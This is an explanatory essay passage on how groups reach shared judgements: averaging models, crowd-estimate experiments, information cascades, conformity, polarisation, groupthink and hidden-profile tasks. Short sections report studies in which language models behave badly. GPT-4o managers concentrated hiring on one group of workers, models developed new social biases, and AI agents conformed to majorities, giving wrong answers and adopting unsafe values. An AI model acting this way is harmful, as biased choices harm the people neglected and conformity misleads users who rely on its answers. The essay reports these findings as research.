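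Hanson and fellow economist Tyler Cowen think persistent disagreement is harder to excuse. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), they describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Aaronson recounts their argument about priors. If two people have different priors because they had different teachers or friends, they shared a prior before those influences, so they really differ in experience. If the difference comes from their genes, each should wonder why their own genes deserve more trust than the other person's.

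Aaronson had expected to explain persistent disagreement by dishonesty or by the amount of conversation and calculation that agreement requires. After finding that short conversations are enough, Aaronson concluded that the main problem was the assumption of a common prior, meaning that people start with the same beliefs before seeing any evidence. Five-year-olds at Sunday school, for instance, are not updating a shared prior over all religions. Aaronson also argues that you can work out what you would believe with someone else's prior without being obliged to adopt it. Calculation is still an obstacle, however, because the number of steps in Aaronson's method for reasoners with limited computing power grows exponentially as they seek closer agreement. Aaronson calls the method impractical.

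Experiments also suggest that many people do not reason this way. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri ran experiments with 665 Indian villagers and 350 students at a Mexican university. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students behaved like Bayesians, while the rest came closer to averaging their neighbours' opinions. *An Experiment on Network Density* (2019) cites this study as part of the growing evidence that people fail to allow for repeated or correlated information.

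### People who average

In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, usually including their own. The weights represent trust and never change. Nobody asks where an opinion came from, so if two friends repeat what a third told them, the listener counts the third friend's evidence twice.

Averaging usually leads to agreement. The highest opinion tends to fall and the lowest to rise, as long as everyone listens to everyone else at least indirectly. Exceptions include two people who each adopt the other's opinion outright and so swap views forever. But an average can't fall outside the range of the opinions that went into it, so the two people who each saw heads in Aumann's example would stay at 2/3 instead of moving to 3/4.

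The group settles on a weighted average of the initial opinions, where each person's weight is their influence. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that your influence is the sum of your listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives you. You therefore gain influence when influential people trust you. If attention is mutual and everyone weights their contacts equally, your influence is proportional to your number of contacts.

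Golub and Jackson assume that the initial opinions are centred on the truth and have independent errors. They prove that a growing group then converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. The case where everyone's initial error has the same variance shows why. The variance of the group's final error is then the variance of one person's initial error multiplied by the sum of the squared influences. If the largest influence is m, that sum is between m² and m, so it shrinks towards zero if and only if m does.

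### A leader who listens

Suppose each member of a group except the leader gives half their weight to the leader's opinion and half to their own. The leader gives half to their own opinion and spreads the other half evenly over everyone else's. If the leader's influence is L, the others have 1 − L between them. The leader gets half of their own influence and half of the others', so L = L/2 + (1 − L)/2 = 1/2, however large the group is. The other n − 1 members share the remaining half equally.

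The variance of the group's final error is therefore 1/4 + 1/(4(n − 1)) of one person's variance, which never falls below a quarter.

| Group size | Error variance with the leader, as a share of one person's | With equal influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| 101 | 25.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,001 | 25.0% | 0.1% |

This group, however large, is never more reliable than four independent people whose opinions count equally. If Galton's 787 entrants had discussed the ox's weight in this way, the standard deviation of their final error would have been about 31 pounds, compared with 2.2 pounds for the simple mean of their guesses.

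Trusting the leader less does not reduce the leader's influence if the leader becomes equally unwilling to listen. If followers give the leader only 10% of their weight, but the leader also gives only 10% to them, the leader's influence is still one half. If the leader gives them 90%, that influence falls to 10%. In this arrangement, influence depends on how much weight the leader receives relative to how much the leader gives out.

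People can also be very influential without a large audience. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which each listens mostly to the person before them and slightly to the person after. Suppose each person gives these two opinions weights of 90% and 10%, and the first person, who has no one before them, gives the 90% to their own opinion. In a long line, the first person's influence is then about 89%, even though only one other person listens to them directly.

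Golub and Jackson's condition also assumes that everyone starts with some information. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), many people start with none and form their first opinions from what reaches them through the network. An informed person's evidence then counts for more if it is the first to reach many people, or to reach people who have many contacts. The group's final opinion may therefore reflect only a fraction of the evidence, even in a network where it would have reflected all of it if everyone had started with some information.

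How quickly a group agrees doesn't show whether it is right. If everyone adopts one person's opinion, they agree immediately but share that person's error. A large group will end up close to the truth if everyone gives nearly all their weight to their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly over the others, though agreement can take a very long time.

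## Does talking make a group's judgement better or worse?

In the averaging model, people who influence one another end up agreeing, and the accuracy of their shared answer depends on whose opinions count most. Researchers have tested this by asking people factual questions, letting them see or discuss other people's answers, and then asking again. The early results seemed to contradict each other.

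### Exchanging numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12. Each student answered six obscure questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, students saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or, in the control condition, nothing. The researchers paid only for estimates close to the truth, so nobody gained by conforming.

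A few students guessed enormous numbers, which raised the average first guess for the murders to 838, when the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and is much less sensitive to extremes. The geometric mean for the murders was 174.

Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of the estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of the geometric mean. The estimates also shifted so that the true value lay nearer the edge of each group's range, and an outsider would have had to include about one more student's estimate at each end to be sure of enclosing it. Yet the students who saw others' answers became more confident than those in the control condition.

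But the students' individual estimates must have improved on average. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if the spread of estimates falls and the error of their average stays the same, the members' average squared error must fall. Suppose three people guess 80, 110 and 140 when the truth is 100, then compare notes and revise to 105, 110 and 115. Their average is still 110, but their average squared error drops from 700 to 117. However, the truth now lies outside their range, and their close agreement could easily mislead an adviser who sees only the revised figures.

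Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), reports that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this fall in individual error. Becker also calculated that the experiment was too small to reliably detect an improvement in the group's estimate. The Zurich experiment is therefore good evidence that exchanging estimates makes people agree and feel more confident, but weak evidence that it doesn't improve the group's estimate.

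### One person at the centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had already run a larger experiment and published it under the same title as the thesis. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person gave one independent estimate and then revised it twice.

In the decentralised networks, each of 40 people saw the average answer of four others. In the centralised networks, one person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. A control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of the first estimates.

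| Arrangement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central person's guess on the truth's side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central person's guess on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The mean answer became more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups, even though the spread of their answers fell by 43%. Individual error fell by 23% in these groups and by 3% in the control groups.

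Whether talking helped a centralised group depended on where the central person's guess happened to fall. That guess pulled the group towards the truth on 30 of 57 questions and away from it on the other 27. The central person could help without being more accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 120, a central guess of 70 is further from the truth than the mean, but it still pulls the mean down towards 100.

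### Who changes their mind

If everyone in a decentralised network gave the same weight to their own opinion, the group's mean would stay roughly where it started. The mean improved instead because people who were further from the truth changed their answers more.

Suppose the truth is 100, Asha guesses 90 and Ben guesses 140, so their average is 115. If each moves 30% of the way towards the other, they reach 105 and 125, and their average is still 115. If Asha moves only 10% of the way and Ben moves 50%, they reach 95 and 115, and their average improves to 105. If Ben is the more stubborn one, moving only 10% while Asha moves 50%, they reach 115 and 135, and their average worsens to 125.

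Becker found that people whose initial estimates were further off tended to revise them more, with a correlation of 0.41. This was partly because inaccurate people tended to start further from their neighbours' estimates and so had more room to move. After allowing for that distance, the correlation was still 0.25. Decentralised groups also tended to improve more when their accurate members held more firmly to their estimates, with a correlation of 0.71 across 59 group estimates.

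People may hold firm because they sense when they are right. An analyst could use this tendency directly instead of relying on its effect in group discussion. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes taking people's resistance to influence into account when combining their estimates.

### Choosing whom to follow

Outside the laboratory, people choose whom to listen to. Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) let participants in groups of 12 make that choice in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*. Over 20 rounds, participants estimated how strongly two quantities were correlated in a scatter plot. Some had clear plots and others had plots with few points or misleading outliers, but nobody knew whose plots were better. After ten rounds, the researchers reshuffled which participants got the better plots.

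The first experiment had 719 participants, all of whom received feedback on performance. Those in fixed networks saw the answers of three assigned people, while those in adaptive networks could choose up to three people to follow and change their choices after each round. Over the whole experiment, the adaptive groups' average estimate had 18% less error than the fixed groups'. In the second half of each ten-round period, after people had time to learn whom to follow, their error was 40% lower than the fixed groups'.

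A second experiment, with 702 participants, varied which scores people could see. Groups that saw everyone's scores had 16% less error in their average estimate than groups whose members saw only their own. The correlation between a person's accuracy and number of followers was 0.62 when everyone's scores were visible, 0.3 when people saw only their own score and 0.2 when they saw none.

The adaptive networks became more centralised over time, yet they were the most accurate. Unlike the groups in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's experiment, these groups could learn whom to follow. The quality of each participant's plots stayed the same for ten rounds, so past scores helped predict future accuracy. In the earlier experiment, people who did well on one type of question were hardly more likely to do well on another, with average correlations below 0.05, so choosing a leader by past results would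 have been little better than choosing one at random.

Even the best performers benefited from seeing other answers, so the followers were not simply copying the best person. Almaatouq and colleagues explain that nobody is best on every question. People tended to keep their first estimate when it was accurate and to move towards others' when it was not, so a strong performer could still benefit on a bad round.

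### Politically uniform groups

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested whether exchanging numbers fails when everyone shares the same bias. According to the news site Inverse, they ran two online experiments with 2,240 people, in groups made up only of Republicans or only of Democrats. Participants answered questions on which supporters of the two parties tend to differ, such as the unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. They then saw the average answer of peers from their own party and could revise their own.

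Estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' answers moved closer together even though neither side heard from the other. Participants had an incentive to be accurate and saw only numbers. Friends arguing about politics have other incentives, such as winning approval for loyalty, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary conversation.

### Discussion in small groups

Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers, and finally gave revised individual answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of independent answers.

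The average of thousands of independent guesses contains almost no noise, so nearly all of its error is bias. If the average of four groups is more accurate, discussion must have reduced that bias. Suppose individual guesses are too high by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The average of thousands of them has an expected squared error of about 100. If discussion cuts the bias to 4 and the standard deviation to 12, the average of four groups has an expected squared error of 16 + 144/4 = 52. Keeping the groups separate also helps, because a mistake that spreads through one group does not reach the others.

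*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes a human follow-up from the same year. Participants individually estimated quantities such as the number of countries in the Southern Hemisphere, then tried to reach a consensus in small groups. The average of the groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of independent answers, and the same procedure worked with language models.

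Even two people can gain from talking. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people brief visual displays and asked each person which one contained a faint target. When the two disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. Pairs who were similarly good at the task did better than their better member, even without being told whether their answers were right, but pairs with very different abilities did worse.

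Bahrami and colleagues explain both results by assuming that people tell each other how confident they are, but not how reliable their confidence is. In their model, a pair's sensitivity to the target is the sum of the two members' sensitivities divided by √2. Two equally sensitive people are therefore 41% more sensitive together than either is alone. If one person has a fifth of the other's sensitivity, the pair's sensitivity is 1.2/√2, or about 85%, of the better person's. The pair does better than its better member only when the weaker one has more than about 41% of the better one's sensitivity.

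### Arguments that people can check

Discussion has its largest effect on puzzles with a provable answer. The best known is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other? Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

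In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave college students a version of this task. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called such answers *demonstrable*. A member who has the right answer can demonstrate it if the group agrees on the rules of reasoning and has enough information, the member has the time and ability to explain it, and the others understand enough to recognise that it is right. One correct member may then be enough to persuade the group. When the answer is harder to prove, a lone correct member usually needs support from someone else.

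A group member might persuade others by being confident rather than right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They gave people written arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, without showing how confident the arguer was. Many people with wrong answers switched to the right one, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. Hearing both sides can also help people who lack expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges improved after reading a debate between two AI systems, but not after consulting a single adviser that argued for one answer.

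### Why the results differ, and what remains unexplained

Most of these findings fit the explanation that exchanging numerical estimates helps when the more accurate people revise theirs less, and that exchanging reasons helps when people can recognise a correct argument. But several results show that this explanation is incomplete.

Some of Moshman and Geil's groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had brought to the discussion, though the samples were small. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group contains at least one solver is 38% for a group of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% for a group of six. Even if every solver had convinced the rest of the group, only about two groups in five should have succeeded, but three in four did.

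Discussion improved estimates on the general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, even though nobody in the group could prove the answer. Perhaps people can recognise a bad argument even when no argument settles the question. For example, someone who compares the tower with a familiar building can show that a guess of 2,000 metres is far too high without knowing the right figure.

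Groups can also get a question wrong when the correct answer is provable. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments that used a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and receive feedback about the group's responses. People could work out the correct answers by logic, but the questions also suggested a single compelling wrong answer, and groups often settled on it. People who admitted at the start that they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently wrong. On such questions, the people least willing to change their answers may be the ones who are wrong, as Koriat found with confident pairs.

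Whether discussion helps also depends on how the first estimates are distributed, regardless of who changes their mind. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that the network's effect depends on those first estimates. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total, including experiments by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. When the first estimates included a long tail of very high guesses, groups with more centralised influence ended up with more accurate averages, but decentralised groups did better when the estimates were distributed more evenly around their centre.

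In the Zurich data, following a randomly chosen leader would usually have been better than following the group's ordinary average. A few wild guesses distorted that average so much that it was closer to the truth than an individual student's first estimate only 21% of the time. The leader's advantage would probably shrink if the group used its median or geometric mean, which are less affected by extreme guesses.

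*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) applies a similar argument to open discussion, in which a talkative or persuasive person can become as influential as the centre of a network. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the effect depends on how many members' guesses are on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Suppose four people guess 50, 60, 70 and 200, averaging 95. If the truth is 75, three of the four would pull the group in the right direction, and open discussion should be more accurate than exchanging numbers. If the truth is 120, only the person who guessed 200 would, and exchanging numbers should be more accurate.

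A group can see whether its first estimates have a long tail without knowing the answer, but it needs the answer to count how many of its members are on the right side. Almaatouq and colleagues note that similar questions tend to produce similarly shaped distributions of estimates, so a group that regularly makes the same kind of estimate could use its past results to decide how much influence any one member should have.

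## How does a group become confident of something false?

A group can settle on a wrong answer because its members copied each other's choices, stopped looking for evidence too early, went along with a majority they privately doubted, or mistook one repeated argument for several. These causes have different remedies, but an outsider who sees only the agreement can't tell them apart. The best clues are what each member knew and what each would say in private.

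### Information cascades

An information cascade is a sequence in which people sensibly copy earlier choices, so that their own evidence stops reaching the group. In a 1992 example from the economist Abhijit Banerjee, a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the people have private tips that B is better, and all the tips are equally reliable. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and picks A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels out their own tip for B, so they follow general opinion and pick A too. The third person learns nothing from the second person's choice, because the second would have picked A with either tip. The third therefore reasons the same way, as does everyone after them, and all hundred people eat at A.

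Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently developed a similar model, from which we can calculate how often a group goes wrong. Suppose workshops decide one after another whether to buy a new machine, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each workshop runs a test that is right two times in three. A workshop can see whether earlier workshops bought the machine, but not their test results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

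A favourable test doubles the odds that the machine is good, and an unfavourable one halves them. The first workshop follows its test. The second does too, because a result that conflicts with the first workshop's choice only brings the odds back to even. If both buy, the odds are 4 to 1 that the machine is good. An unfavourable test would lower the third workshop's odds only to 2 to 1, so it buys whatever its test shows. The fourth workshop therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and faces the same odds, as does every later workshop. If the first two choices differ, the third workshop is in the same position as the first.

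The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. Since a split only restarts the process, a correct cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one, and the group ends up wrong one time in five, however many workshops join. The majority result of five independent tests would be right 79% of the time, almost matching the cascade's 80%, and the majority result of 101 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

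The exact figure depends on what people do when the evidence is balanced. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed they toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 29%, because the second person's choice is then a less reliable guide to their test result.

A workshop that understands all this should be only 80% confident that the cascade is right before running its own test. One that mistakes a thousand purchases for a thousand favourable tests will be practically certain. The experiments with Indian villagers and Mexican students suggest that this mistake is common.

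### When cascades break

Even a cascade of a thousand workshops rests on a lead of two favourable tests, so a little new evidence can break it. If someone publishes one unfavourable test, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A workshop whose own test is also unfavourable then has balanced evidence and declines to buy, so private tests affect choices again. A workshop with a much more reliable test can also break the cascade.

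Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public evidence when private signals are right 75% of the time. Without any public evidence, the 1,000th person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if one extra signal becomes public per 1,000 people on average, and to 98% with ten. The group does better still if people can see each other's evidence as well as their choices, because it then almost certainly settles on the right answer eventually.

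Fragility also helps to distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment or dislike standing out, each new follower makes the pattern harder to break, which doesn't happen in a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a New Mexico village, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old variety. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

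A better-informed leader can make the group less accurate by going first. Suppose everyone knows that the first workshop's test is right 70% of the time, while the others' are still right two times in three. The second workshop now trusts the first one's result more than its own, so it copies the first, and so does every later workshop. The group is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which reduces the influence of senior judges on the others.

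Cascades are also less likely when people can give finely graded answers. If each workshop published how likely it thought the machine was to be good, each estimate would reflect that workshop's own test, and the evidence would keep accumulating.

### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory of information cascades in 1997. Six participants guessed in turn which of two urns was being used. Before guessing, each saw a private draw from the urn, which pointed to the right answer two times in three. When early guesses favoured one urn, later participants usually followed them regardless of their own draw. But Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues point out in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that participants whose draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

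Goeree and colleagues suspected that six people were too few to show what happens next, so they ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people. Cascades formed in every sequence, but only 25 sequences had one that lasted to the end without a break. In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had seen a draw that contradicted it, so later participants had good reason to treat a break as evidence. When a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it more than 21% of the time, whereas correct cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6% of the time.

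Under the 1992 model, the people who broke the cascades were making a mistake, but the group learned from it. The one-in-five figure therefore describes perfect reasoners in a simplified setting. The people in these experiments started cascades as readily as perfect reasoners would, but they often broke them.

In an informational cascade, people would make the same choice whatever private evidence they could plausibly have received. Matching choices alone don't prove that a cascade has formed, because everyone may have evidence pointing the same way. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore asked participants about their beliefs as well as observing their choices.

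### Stopping the search too soon

A group that shares all its evidence can also reach a false conclusion if disappointing early results stop it from collecting more. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly chose whichever of two methods looked better so far. Communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on a method faster than communities with fewer connections, but were more likely to settle on the worse one.

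Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Six doctors each try the new treatment on five patients and give it up if it cures fewer than half of them. If they don't compare results, each doctor has a 32% chance of giving up, but the chance that all six do is only about 0.1%, so someone will almost certainly continue testing and may later persuade the others. If they instead pool their 30 results before deciding, there is about a 10% chance that fewer than half the patients recovered, in which case all six give up and nobody collects the evidence that would correct them.

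But if the six doctors are kept apart, on average about two of them will abandon the better treatment after their first five patients. The philosophers Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied to Zollman in 2017 that sparse communication helps only when the community is small, its members run few trials, and the options are nearly equal. If each of the six doctors had treated 100 patients, the chance of the pooled results misleading them would have been less than one in a million, and they would have done better to share their results at once.

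In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) found a similar problem in a hiring game. Ten managers repeatedly chose which of ten groups of workers to hire from and learned whether each hire succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's choices and results in full. The game had two versions, one in which one group of workers was better than the rest and one in which all ten groups were equally good.

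Each manager was a simulated Bayesian reasoner, a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, or one of 2,000 people recruited online. The last two columns of the table show how concentrated hiring was when all ten groups were equally good. Gao and Bai measured this with entropy, which the table converts into the number of groups that would give the same entropy if managers hired equally from each.

| Managers | Rounds | Extra successes from sharing, when one group was best | Equivalent number of groups hired, no sharing | Equivalent number of groups hired, with sharing |
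|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reasoners | 1,000 | 2.1% | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.8% | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | 8.5 | 3.0 |

Sharing results helped the managers find the best group if there was one. When no group was best, a few lucky early hires made one group look better to all ten managers at once, so they hired more from it and tested the others less. GPT-4o managers who shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group.

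Managers working alone may also have had favourites, but different managers could favour different groups, which would even out across the market. Sharing led them to favour the same group. This mistake harmed workers in the neglected groups, but because every group was equally good, it didn't hurt the managers' results, and nothing in those results gave them a reason to correct it.

The later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds hiring professionals and finds the same pattern. The ranking of the kinds of manager is less certain. GPT-4o concentrated its hiring the most, but it played four times as many rounds as the people and received summaries of past results that the researchers had prepared. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o, but greater ability might not solve the problem, since even the Bayesian reasoners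 concentrated their hiring to some extent. Gao and Bai found that starting with optimistic beliefs about every group, or using methods that explore more, reduced the concentration but didn't eliminate it.

Revealing everyone's evidence can break a cascade, but these managers had already seen all the available evidence. They needed someone to keep trying the neglected groups.

A single decision maker can also stop exploring too soon. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that formed new biases this way. According to the news site Tech Brew, the models filled 40 positions with candidates from four invented ethnic groups and pigeonholed the groups more strongly than people did.

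Copying others sometimes helps. Someone who has bad luck with a risky option may avoid it and never discover that it pays better on average, but seeing others choose it can tempt them to try again. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* explores this effect in simulations and an experiment with 585 people.

### Conformity

People in a cascade copy others because they think the others are probably right. People may also repeat a majority's answer to avoid standing out, even if they believe it is wrong.

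In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer on about a third of those trials, although people judging alone hardly ever made a mistake. About a quarter of participants never conformed. Conformity fell sharply if one other person gave the right answer, or if participants wrote their answers privately.

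Later studies have also found this effect. Rod Bond and Peter Smith reviewed 133 such studies in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s but had not disappeared. In a Swiss replication that Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader published in 2023, participants again gave the majority's wrong answer about a third of the time. Paying participants for correct answers reduced this to a quarter.

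A secret ballot can show which kind of copying happened. People who went along with the group to avoid disapproval never shared its belief, and in secret they can vote for their own answer. People in a cascade will vote the same way in secret, because they believe the earlier choices are good evidence. To reconsider, they need to hear the reasons behind those choices.

The two kinds of copying can occur together. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) rewarded some groups for conforming, to imitate proceedings where people benefit from matching each other's reports. They observed substantial cascades.

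Language models also follow majorities. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes research in *Science Advances* in which AI agents reached a consensus, without outside prompting, by adopting the popular opinion. This is useful when any shared choice will do. But Dolan also reports two later preprints that suggest the same tendency can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. Models that had done very well alone on a simple visual test began confidently giving wrong answers under pressure to conform.

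A model that follows a majority may be treating the other answers as evidence, or it may simply have learned to agree. Varying the majority's track record could help distinguish the two. A model that treats answers as evidence should follow a usually accurate majority more readily than a majority that answers at random.

### Group polarisation

Discussion often moves a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a 1969 study by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who already liked President de Gaulle became more favourable to him after discussion, while their mildly negative view of Americans became more negative. In a 2007 study by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed climate policy, affirmative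 action and same-sex civil unions. Their members' views generally became more extreme and more alike.

Members of a group that leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side. They may also want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and found support for both explanations, but the effect of arguments was usually larger.

Becoming more extreme is not necessarily a mistake. In Aumann's coin example, two people who had each seen heads were right to move from 2/3 to 3/4 when they learned what the other had seen. The Colorado discussions were about policy opinions, so they show that groups shifted but not that they became less accurate.

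A group can become confident of something false by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose six committee members each start with even odds on a claim, then read the same newspaper report, which doubles the odds. Each is now 67% confident. If they discuss the claim and each assumes that the other five read separate reports, they will double the odds six times, to 64 to 1, and become 98% confident. Six independent reports would justify that confidence, but they read only one, so they should have stayed at 67%. If the report is false, they are now almost certain of a falsehood. They could discover the mistake by asking each other where they heard the claim.

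Like-minded groups don't always become less accurate. The all-Republican and all-Democrat groups improved their estimates, perhaps because their members exchanged only numbers and so heard no one-sided arguments.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1972 to explain foreign-policy disasters such as the failed US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that close-knit groups, especially isolated ones under stress with a forceful leader, can value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans critically. Members keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and mistake silence for consent.

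These behaviours are familiar, but there is only weak evidence that they form a distinct syndrome with the causes Janis described. Janis drew mainly on historical cases whose outcomes he already knew, which made it easy to find signs of bad decision-making in the groups that failed. In 1998, Roderick Kramer used newly declassified records to argue that political calculation explained the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions better than groupthink did.

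Experiments have not supported the full theory either. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller concluded in a 1993 review that most support came from case studies and experiments rarely tested the whole theory. Close-knit groups, which are central to the theory, have not consistently made worse decisions. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms also appear in ordinary groups that lack the conditions Janis thought necessary. If so, conformity and polarisation may explain most of what Janis observed.

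Experiments give somewhat better support for the leader's behaviour as a cause. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts when their leader promoted a preferred solution than when the leader encouraged open discussion. Whether the team members already knew each other made little difference.

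## Why do groups overlook what only one member knows, and can an AI member help?

Asha, Ben and Carla could have worked out that their machine part would be late, but only if each of them had mentioned one fact. Psychologists study this problem with *hidden profiles*, group tasks in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts that each holds alone. The facts each member starts with make a worse option look best, so the whole group can agree on it for what seem like good reasons.

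### How the task works

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to decide which of three invented cities should host a large sporting event. There were ten facts about each city, and each member received only 14 or 15 of the 30. A favourable fact counted as one point, a neutral one as zero and an unfavourable one as minus one.

| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
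|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Green's | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange's | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pink's | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Red's | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the five members' scores | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Eldoron is clearly the best city, but each member's list of facts favours Myloria. Five of Eldoron's seven advantages, such as its easy public transport, appear on only one member's list. Each of Myloria's five advantages appears on at least two lists, while two of its three drawbacks appear on only one.

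As with the machine part, combining the members' answers would give the wrong result, but a fairly short discussion could correct it. Pink starts with 1 point for Eldoron and 3 for Myloria, and knows none of the five Eldoron advantages that appear on only one list. Hearing any three of them would raise Eldoron to 4 and put it ahead.

### What human groups do

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985 with a mock political caucus. Students read partial descriptions of the candidates and then met to choose one. Together, each group's members had enough information to identify the best candidate, but the groups tended to choose whoever had the most supporters at the start. What members remembered before and after suggested that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted picture of the candidates.

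In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden profile studies. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone had than of those that only one member had. They were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all started with every fact. Groups that mentioned a larger share of the unshared facts tended to make better decisions. Meeting in person rather than communicating by computer made no clear difference.

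Groups make better decisions when their members disagree at the start. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave a personnel-selection task to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members favoured different candidates did better, even if all of those candidates were wrong, and groups did best when someone already favoured the right one. The groups that disagreed discussed the facts more intensively, which accounted for much of their advantage.

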